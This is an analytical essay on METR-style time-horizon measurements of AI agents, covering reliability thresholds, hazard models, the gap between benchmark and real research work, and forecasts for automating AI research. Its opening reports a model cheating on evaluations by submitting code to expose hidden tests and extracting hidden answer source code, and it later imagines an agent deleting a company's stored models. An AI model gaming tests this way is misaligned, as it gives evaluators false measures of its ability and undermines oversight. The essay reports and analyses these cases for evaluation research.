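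The next major measurement also failed, this time because the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, it included code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to score its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

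METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of handling attempts in which the agent cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures can make the horizon too short, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

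The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which of these numbers is used. With the first, the horizon did not grow between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, while with the third it doubled about once a month. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, and it judged the model's capability using other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

METR believes that task instructions and scaffold prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon under slightly different instructions.

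### Newer measurements

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses much longer tasks to address the ceiling. Its title describes capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, which shows that METR doesn't regard the problem as solved. According to Newsroom America's account of the update, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and models are stronger at coding than at tasks that need judgement. Longer tasks can restore the upper end of the scale, but human times are hardest to obtain for these tasks.

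OpenAI's data on its own researchers' work offer a check on the growth rate that doesn't depend on METR's suite. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

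We can use METR's curve to estimate a rough doubling time from these percentages. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, the curve through the March figures has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and the curve through the October figures has one of about 2.2 hours. The horizon would then have doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's trend since 2024 but faster than its trend since 2019. This estimate is crude because each curve is based on only two points, and OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself.

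## Should the threshold be read at 50 percent, 80 percent or higher reliability?

METR's headline horizons are the task lengths at which an agent succeeds half the time. Few companies would let an agent with that record replace a researcher unless someone caught its failures. METR's curve also gives a horizon for any higher success rate, and for the strongest models that horizon is much shorter.

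### Horizons at other success rates

Rearranging METR's curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), gives the task length t at which an agent reaches any success rate p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals 1, so t equals h. It falls to 1/4 at 80%, 1/9 at 90% and 1/99 at 99%. A flatter curve (smaller β) makes the horizon shrink faster as the required success rate rises.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. METR's post on modelling assumptions implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, since it gives 1 hour 16 minutes after a noise correction that added 9%. So (1/4)^(1/β) is 70/719, or about 0.097. Taking logarithms gives 1/β ≈ 1.68, so β is about 0.6, and two more horizons follow:

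- 90%: 719 × (1/9)^1.68 ≈ 18 minutes
- 99%: 719 × (1/99)^1.68 ≈ 0.32 minutes, or about 20 seconds

The last figure comes from the part of the fitted curve that METR trusts least. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which makes the 80% horizon too short and can distort the 99% horizon even more. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Opus 4.6 is 99% reliable only on tasks like picking a shell script out of four file names.

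METR's experiment of counting every task under 15 minutes as a success gives an idea of how much a fitted curve can understate the 99% horizon. With those tasks all counted as successes, the agent's 99% horizon should be at least 15 minutes. But the curve fitted to the altered data, with horizons of about 9 hours at 50% and a little over 2 hours at 80%, implies a 99% horizon of only four or five minutes.

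METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, it identified seven as problematic. If no agent could pass those seven, even a perfect agent would score only 96%.

The 80% horizon is also in dispute. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's data with a model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The refit gave 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than the easy ones raise it.

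Moss first took METR's figure to describe tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew that interpretation after METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that the curve is fitted to all tasks at each length. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspects Moss's values are so low because they include tasks whose human times are only estimates. Kwa admitted that "80% success was an afterthought" when METR began.

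### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but offers no reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple one. Suppose that every minute of human working time in a task carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. This risk is called the hazard. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

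p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

Under this model, the 80% horizon is always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, METR's 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 0.10.

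By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a re-analysis of METR's data that used Weibull curves, which add a parameter k for how the hazard changes:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model's k was below 1, and most were around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

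The table below compares the curves for Opus 4.6. The shared-slope and Weibull rows are calculated from METR's published fits.

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, half-life of 12 hours | 0.32 | 12 h | 3 h 50 min | 1 h 50 min | 10 min |
| METR's curve, one slope for all models | 0.19 | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 36 min | 2 min |
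| METR's curve, the model's own slope | 0.10 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 18 min | 20 s |
| Weibull, k of about 0.5 | 0.10 | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 15 min | 8 s |

The constant-hazard curve fits worst, since it puts the 80% horizon at nearly four hours. The other curves are hard to rank. Ord reports that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and METR found that both curves predicted results on hidden task families about equally well. METR's shared-slope version did best on that test, so its row is probably the safest to use. At 99%, the four estimates differ by a factor of about 75. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

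Because horizons grow exponentially, requiring a higher success rate delays when an agent reaches a given task length. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the delay relative to the 50% horizon is 10 to 15 months for the 80% horizon and 16 to 23 months for the 90% horizon, depending on which of METR's two slopes is right. These delays assume that the ratios between the horizons stay fixed. Kwa and colleagues supported this for 80% by finding nearly equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, but they could not measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%.

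*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a Weibull k below 1 can arise even when an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it gets further through a task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks of every length and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate drops from 100% to 75% as task length increases from zero to one hour, but only from 52% to 47% as it increases from four hours to eight. The hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task, because the agent has already failed most of the harder tasks by four hours.

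Repeated runs can help tell these explanations apart. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes in a row should be rarer than that. Zhao found no model in METR's data for which two successes in a row were clearly rarer. For the five strongest models tested on METR's original suite, the results suggested a rising hazard. On the newer suite, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

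All of this depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Even a rising hazard might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard that accelerates over long runs, but its projected success rate falls only from 42% at eight steps to 24% at a hundred, far more slowly than it would even with a constant risk per step. METR's horizons therefore give no good reason to expect agents to become safer to leave alone once they are well into a project.

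### Errors in a chain of tasks

The usual argument for demanding high reliability is that errors compound. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of success is p^n. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the example of 20 steps at 95% each, which all succeed only 36% of the time. Ten steps at 80% each all succeed 11% of the time. To finish all ten 80% of the time, an agent needs about 98% reliability on each step.

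METR's results for Opus 4.6 provide a check on this formula. The model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so the formula predicts 11% success on a task made up of ten 70-minute steps, or about 12 hours of work. METR's curve gives 50% at that length. A gap remains when the shared slope is used instead of the flattened one. Success on 50-minute tasks is then 87%, which would compound to 26% over ten steps, or 8 hours 20 minutes, where the curve again gives 50%.

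The formula assumes that failures are independent, but agents' failures are not. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that lacks a piece of knowledge fails whenever that knowledge is needed, while an agent that has the knowledge a project requires may complete all ten steps.

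*The Reliability Gap* (Merlet Echavarría, 2026), a preprint that Zhao discusses, found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If every task of a given length were equally hard, an even chance of four straight successes would require an 84% success rate on each run. On Opus 4.6's curve, the task length for that rate is about 16 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

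A success rate on a long task already reflects the mistakes an agent makes and repairs during it, so compounding that rate over the task's steps would count them twice. Compounding matters more when an agent strings together tasks that METR would measure separately. For example, a junior researcher might clean a dataset on Monday, train a model on it on Tuesday and write up the results on Friday. If an agent does this work and nobody notices an error in the cleaning, all the later work is wasted, however well the agent does it.

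### The cost of checking

People can stop errors from spreading by checking each result, but checking takes time. METR's argument against an early tenfold speed-up relies on this, because work can't become ten times faster if review alone takes more than a tenth of the original time.

A simple model adds the agent's failures to METR's argument. Suppose a person reviews every result, catches every failure, and redoes the failed tasks from scratch. If reviewing a result takes a fraction r of the time needed to do the task by hand, and the agent succeeds on a fraction p of tasks, then the remaining human time is r + (1 − p) of the original, and the speed-up is 1/(r + 1 − p).

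| Agent's success rate | Review takes 2% of the original time | Review takes 10% | Review takes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 80% | 4.5x | 3.3x | 2x |
| 90% | 8.3x | 5x | 2.5x |
| 99% | 33x | 9.1x | 3.2x |

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can't make people more than five times faster, even if review takes no time, because they still have to do a fifth of the work. A tenfold speed-up requires a success rate above 90% and very quick review. Doubling people's speed is much easier, since an 80% agent can do it even when review takes 30% of the time the work would take them.

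The model leaves out some important ways to lose or save time. A failed attempt may contain most of a working solution, in which case finishing it takes less time than starting again. Tracking down a subtle fault in unfamiliar code can take longer than writing the code would have. Reviewers also miss errors, and a wrong result that gets into later experiments may waste far more work than the original task required.

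How much of an agent's work people have to check depends on whether they can tell in advance which results are likely to be wrong, and they can't learn that from its success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports separate measures for accuracy and for several aspects of reliability, including whether an agent gets the same result each time and whether its stated confidence matches its actual success. If an agent succeeded 80% of the time and accurately flagged the other 20%, people would need to check only the flagged work.

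Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models released over two years, while accuracy rose. This is compatible with METR's finding that 80% horizons double about as fast as 50% horizons, because METR measures how long a task can be before the average success rate drops below 80%. An agent's 80% horizon could therefore grow without the agent getting better at recognising its own failures.

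Rabanser and colleagues also left their safety score out of the overall reliability average because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that launches a hundred training runs and deletes the company's stored models during one has a 99% success rate, but the company wouldn't let it work unsupervised again.

### Repairs, retries and human failures

Agents catch some of their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer model adapted much better after something went wrong, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. Fixing even some mistakes makes a large difference over a chain of steps. Suppose an agent gets 80% of steps right at the first attempt and later fixes three quarters of the rest. Its success rate per step rises to 95%, and its chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 11% to 60%.

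This matters most for mistakes that only become visible later, such as a badly cleaned dataset that produces implausible results the next day. A human researcher would go back and clean the data again. METR's suite can't measure how often an agent would correct a mistake from an earlier task, because each run covers a single task.

Repeating failed runs also helps when a program can easily score the result, but not on tasks that an agent always fails. For GPT-5, these were about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If GPT-5 has an even chance on each task where its results were mixed, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%. More attempts can't raise it above 67%, so retries alone would not turn GPT-5's 50% horizon into an 80% horizon.

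On METR's tasks, according to Ord, human experts had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours by METR's own measure. However, their success rate was still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, while a constant hazard would reduce it to 0.4% after those eight half-lives (Ord's paper mistakenly gives about 6%). The later Weibull analysis estimated k at about 0.37 for humans, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an AI would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

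As Ord points out, some of this difference may come from pooling people of varying ability, which makes success appear to fall more slowly. METR's contractors also did not know the projects and could give up when bored, so their record probably understates what a company's own researchers achieve. It is still unreasonable to require 99% success on whole research projects from an AI when no human researcher would manage it, though a human employee usually knows when a project is failing and tells someone.

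### Matching the success rate to the work

The 50% horizon is the relevant one when a failed attempt wastes little and is easy to spot. A team that wants a faster version of a program can have an agent try overnight, run the tests in the morning and throw away whatever didn't work. A single success may save many hours of a programmer's time.

The 80% horizon is a better guide when an agent works like an assistant and a researcher reviews its finished tasks. The researcher must redo or repair about one task in five, but can still work several times faster if review is quick. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also use 80% horizons, although their milestone requires an AI that a company values more than all its human engineers.

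An agent needs at least 98% reliability on each task when its output goes unchecked into another agent's work, when a mistake would waste an expensive training run, or when a company wants a tenfold speed-up. METR's task suite can't currently establish a time horizon at that level, so a company would have to count failures on its own work. It would need hundreds of attempts at similar tasks to estimate the failure rate with any precision.

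Anthropic's former entry-level researcher threshold required full automation of the job, so no supervisor would remain to redo the fifth of the work that fails at 80% reliability. A 50% horizon of several weeks would not be enough. An 80% horizon at the length of whole projects comes closer, since human researchers' projects also fail. But the agent would have to notice and report its failures about as well as a junior employee does. If it has to complete ten tasks in sequence to finish a project and can't go back to repair earlier ones, it needs about 98% reliability on each task to finish 80% of projects.

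## How far does the horizon shrink or stretch on real research work?

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon applies to METR's tidy test tasks. Estimated horizons on real work range from about 20 times shorter to more than 20 times longer, depending on the kind of work.

### Converting a factor into a delay

If agents' horizons on real work are k times shorter than on METR's tasks, they reach any given length log2(k) doublings later. A factor of three means a delay of 1.6 doublings, or about six months if horizons double every four months. A factor of ten means a delay of 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. If the factor stays constant, the delay is the same however distant the threshold is.

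Slower growth on real work can delay a threshold far more than a shorter current horizon does. Kwa and colleagues give an example based on OpenAI's o1 model, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon (167 working hours) was eight doublings away, so the trend would reach it in 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to the wait, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

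The same arithmetic for an agent that starts with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks gives these waiting times:

| Assumption | Time to a one-month horizon (167 hours) | Time to a one-year horizon (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Real work is like METR's tasks, doubling every 4 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| Horizon on real work is three times shorter | 22 months | 36 months |
| Horizon on real work starts equal but doubles every 8 months | 30 months | 59 months |

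Repeated measurements can show which assumption is closer to the truth. If METR's horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon doubles every eight months, the factor between them almost triples in a year.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues checked METR's longer tasks for 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, or no way to test an answer before submitting it. The average task had 3.2 of these signs, and none had more than 8.

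Among tasks of the same length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. An agent that succeeds half the time on an average task would therefore succeed about 26% of the time on one three points messier. On METR's shared-slope curve, making the task 3.6 times longer would lower the success rate by the same amount.

That conversion is reasonable only within the range of scores METR observed. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Even for a score of 9, the correction could be tenfold or sixtyfold, depending on whether each point lowers the success rate by a fixed amount or shortens the horizon by a fixed proportion. The analysis is therefore not enough to calculate a correction for a whole research project.

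The effect may also be overestimated, because Kwa and colleagues chose signs they expected to trouble the models of the time. In one experiment, they gave the files in a search task meaningless names and made the question vaguer. Human completion time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name of a report, didn't find it and guessed. The vaguer question led it to search more widely.

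Messiness did not slow progress in this data. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and tidier groups. This is the most direct evidence for a constant factor, but it comes from short, mildly messy tasks and models that are now old.

### People who already know the project

To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories with contractors who had never seen it, using five real problems from the repository. Three problems took a maintainer five minutes each and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes. The contractors thus took 5 to 18 times as long.

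The agents, which ran on 2024 models, did about as well as the contractors' times predicted but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. They failed one of the five-minute problems, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, in all of about 30 runs. Contractors were often unfamiliar with the tools, while the agents knew the tools but struggled with the larger codebase.

If the factor of 5 to 18 holds for long tasks, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an established employee's work. But the four comparisons also fit the possibility that newcomers need a fixed amount of time, about 80 minutes, to learn the code. The contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes each time, even on the problem that took the maintainer four times as long as the others. If the learning time is fixed, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to more than ten hours of an employee's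 work and needs little correction.

Four short problems aren't enough to settle this. Longer work may well depend on more background knowledge, so the extra time may grow with the task. But Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon could pick up context as a new employee does, since new hires take about a month to become useful.

### Scoring by people instead of tests

Automated tests can check whether code works, but they don't easily measure whether anyone would want to maintain it. METR first tested how much this matters in its *Research Update* (August 2025), in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests (proposed changes to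 the code) and judged that none could go into the project as it stood.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task took. An agent can therefore save a developer considerable time even on a task that counts as a failure.

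In a larger, later study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers were not told which pull requests were written by people and which by AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written ones that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR based this adjustment on 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, of which the maintainers accepted only 68% on a second look.

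METR also converted both kinds of score into 50% horizons. The ratios below are calculated from its horizons in rounded minutes, except the last, which METR reports directly.

| Model | Horizon when tests decide | Horizon when maintainers decide | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
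| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | About 7 |

The large gap is METR's firmest finding, but its exact size is uncertain. Most SWE-bench problems are similar in length, so METR had to extend the curves beyond its data. The horizons also appear to use the maintainers' raw decisions, in which case part of the gap reflects strict reviewing. Each agent had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the style and code quality problems.

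The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

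One reason to expect some gap to persist is that developers can train a model on any task that a program can score, and they do so extensively, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out. Agents may therefore improve at passing tests without improving as much at what the tests leave out.

### Work that is cheap to check

The horizon is much longer on some software work than on METR's suite. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in early 2026 that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. He thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of only four, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

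On such tasks, an agent can write a large set of tests and keep changing its program until the program passes them. The agent may make poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. Greenblatt put the 50% horizon for this work at between a month and several years, and expected a much shorter horizon at 90% success.

His estimate rests partly on his own experiments. He built software to coordinate the agents and gave them two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality with some bugs, and he occasionally gave them reminders. He also cites a compiler that Claude wrote almost on its own, cybersecurity results, and some then-unpublished results from METR and Epoch AI.

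Little of an AI company's research fits this description. Greenblatt counts writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building well-defined internal tools, and some experiments with prompts as work that does. Most machine learning research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about what to try and how to read the results. When he gave agents an AI research task to improve something already well optimised, they made somewhere from a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

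For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap "doesn't currently seem to be rapidly growing". He mentions this in passing and gives no data. Both of his factors are his own judgement, although the 20-fold one is better supported. Together, they still suggest that an agent could take over months of a junior researcher's programming while failing at an afternoon's work that involves deciding what to do.

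### Evidence from research itself

OpenAI's records of its agents' work allow a more direct comparison. The agents' success rates in March 2026 implied a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes on the company's own research tasks. METR had just measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14 times longer. The comparison is loose because it is between OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model. If OpenAI measures task length by how long its own researchers would take, their knowledge of the project could also account for much of the gap.

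The horizon at 80% success looks worse. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), futurist and novelist Ramez Naam read an OpenAI chart as showing that the company's 80% horizon on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. In a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data up to October and found that the horizon had grown since June, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

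This seems to conflict with the rise in OpenAI's 50% horizon from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. However, the same curves imply that the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, which made the curve flatter.

The calculation is fragile because it extends curves based on tasks of two to eight hours down to 15 minutes. Changing each October percentage by one point could put the result anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes. The calculation agrees with Naam's reading, but it can't establish a growth rate.

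Trends in real work are also hard to interpret because people choose what to delegate. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, so the success rate could stay flat even as the agents become more capable. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

Whole research projects are a harder test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a horizon, but they suggest that engineering skill is no longer enough to predict success. This fits Greenblatt's experience that poor judgement was the main obstacle when he tried to automate small safety research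 projects.

### A constant factor or slower growth?

The next table applies each correction to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The delays assume that the horizon doubles every four months and that the factor stays constant.

| Kind of work or measurement | Change to the horizon | 12 hours becomes | Change in arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas | 20 times longer or more | 240 hours or more | At least 17 months earlier |
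| Random tasks inside AI companies, on Greenblatt's estimate | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 hours | 4 to 6 months later |
| Tasks three points messier than METR's average | 3.6 times shorter | 3 h 20 min | 7 months later |
| Code that maintainers must accept | About 7 times shorter | 1 h 40 min | 11 months later |
| Length measured by an established employee's time | 5 to 18 times shorter | 40 min to 2 h 24 min | 9 to 17 months later |
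| OpenAI's own research tasks | About 14 times shorter | 50 min | 15 months later |

Multiplying the corrections together would count the same difficulties more than once. For example, the lack of an automatic score is one of METR's 16 signs of messiness, and maintainers reject some code for breaking project conventions that a newcomer wouldn't know. The estimates from inside AI companies already include all these difficulties, so they are the better guide to research work. The gap between Greenblatt's factor of two to three and OpenAI's factor of about 14 equals 9 to 11 months of progress.

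At 50% success, the evidence favours a constant or slowly growing factor between time horizons on METR's tasks and on real research work. METR found equal gains on its messier and tidier tasks, and Greenblatt saw no rapid growth in the gap inside AI companies. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every four months on METR's tasks. At those rates, the factor between the two horizons would double only every 20 months.

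As tasks get longer, the horizon on real work will probably grow more slowly than the horizon on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues found that longer tasks tend to be messier, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. If the correction between the two horizons doubles whenever real tasks become ten times longer, an agent's horizon on METR's suite would have to grow 20-fold for its horizon on real work to grow from one hour to ten. The horizon on real work would then double every 5.2 months when METR's doubled every four, which is close to the rate in OpenAI's data.

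Greenblatt thinks that agents' judgement in unclear situations is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. If the parts of a researcher's job that agents have yet to take over depend on judgement, a factor measured on today's mix of tasks will be too small for them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

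The case for slower growth is strongest at 80% success, where Naam's reading and the curves from OpenAI's data both show little change for much of 2026. If that continues, agents will finish increasingly long tasks about half the time without becoming reliable on short ones, so applying a constant factor to METR's trend won't give a date for automating a research job.

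## Which horizon has been proposed as enough, and when would the trend reach it?

Forecasters have proposed horizons from six weeks to 125 years (at 2,000 working hours a year) as enough for AI to take over the coding at an AI company. None of these proposals is for Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold.

### One month of work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take that long to become useful. They also relied on the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries.

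Kwa and colleagues note that Ngo's description covers every kind of intellectual work, while METR's marker covers only software and research tasks. They chose the marker because AI might produce great economic value or do catastrophic harm at that point, and did not claim that AI at that horizon would automate a research job. They expected substantial automation of AI research to begin earlier, at horizons of "tens of hours".

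In 2025, METR's central estimate was that AI would reach a horizon of one working month in mid-2029, but growth has since been faster than it assumed. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, which is at most 3.4 doublings short of one month. If horizons double every four months, the best model will reach one month by late June 2027. This projection assumes a 50% success rate on METR's tidy tasks, so AI will probably take longer to become capable of a whole job.

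### The superhuman coder in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its timing is based on *Timelines Forecast* (2025), by Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR. The forecast estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder".

Such an AI can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not thinking of experiments or deciding which ones to run.

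The two forecasters used 80% horizons but disagreed about the length:

| Forecaster | Median horizon required | 80% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |

Lifland thought an AI should be able to automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently complete real projects that would take the best engineers six months. He multiplied the six months by 20 to get a horizon on METR's suite, because METR's tasks lack difficulties of real work such as poor feedback, and because the people METR times are less skilled than the best engineers and new to the code. His upper limit of 1,200 years is so high because it allows for the possibility that METR's suite is a very poor guide to real work.

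Jurkovic pointed out that METR's own human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before its horizon reached months. He expected an AI with a one-month horizon to automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. An AI that needs this help might not meet the entry-level threshold, which requires full automation.

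Lifland's choice of 80% was also a judgement. He reasoned that an AI whose abilities were as even as a person's could match human coders with a success rate a little below 50%, because METR sets task lengths from successful human attempts only. The AIs of 2025 were much more uneven and might have needed over 90%. He expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven than those models and settled on 80%, partly because METR publishes horizons at that level.

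### A shorter horizon plus separate gaps

Lifland put more weight on another method in the same forecast, which estimates the differences between tests and real work separately instead of accounting for them all with one very long horizon. It starts with an AI that completes one-month software projects 80% of the time, given clear instructions and tests to check its work. The forecasters then estimated how long AI developers would need to close each remaining gap. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

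| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

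These estimates can be converted back into horizons. Without speed and cost, which are weak indicators of ability, Lifland's medians add up to 17.6 months, Jurkovic's to 10.6 and FutureSearch's to 48.4. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, a one-month horizon would grow over those periods to about 15 months, 5 months and 144 years. Adding medians is crude, but the calculation shows how a forecaster who expects the gaps to take four years to close, or nearly eleven doublings, can arrive at a required horizon of more than a century.

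All the forecasters expected the lack of clear instructions and tests to be one of the larger gaps. FutureSearch noted that agents on RE-Bench problems checked their score about ten times as often as human experts did, so they would lose more than people would without a score. Lifland expected long coding projects to teach an AI much of what it needs to work without one. But he admitted that progress on easily scored benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

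### The Automated Coder

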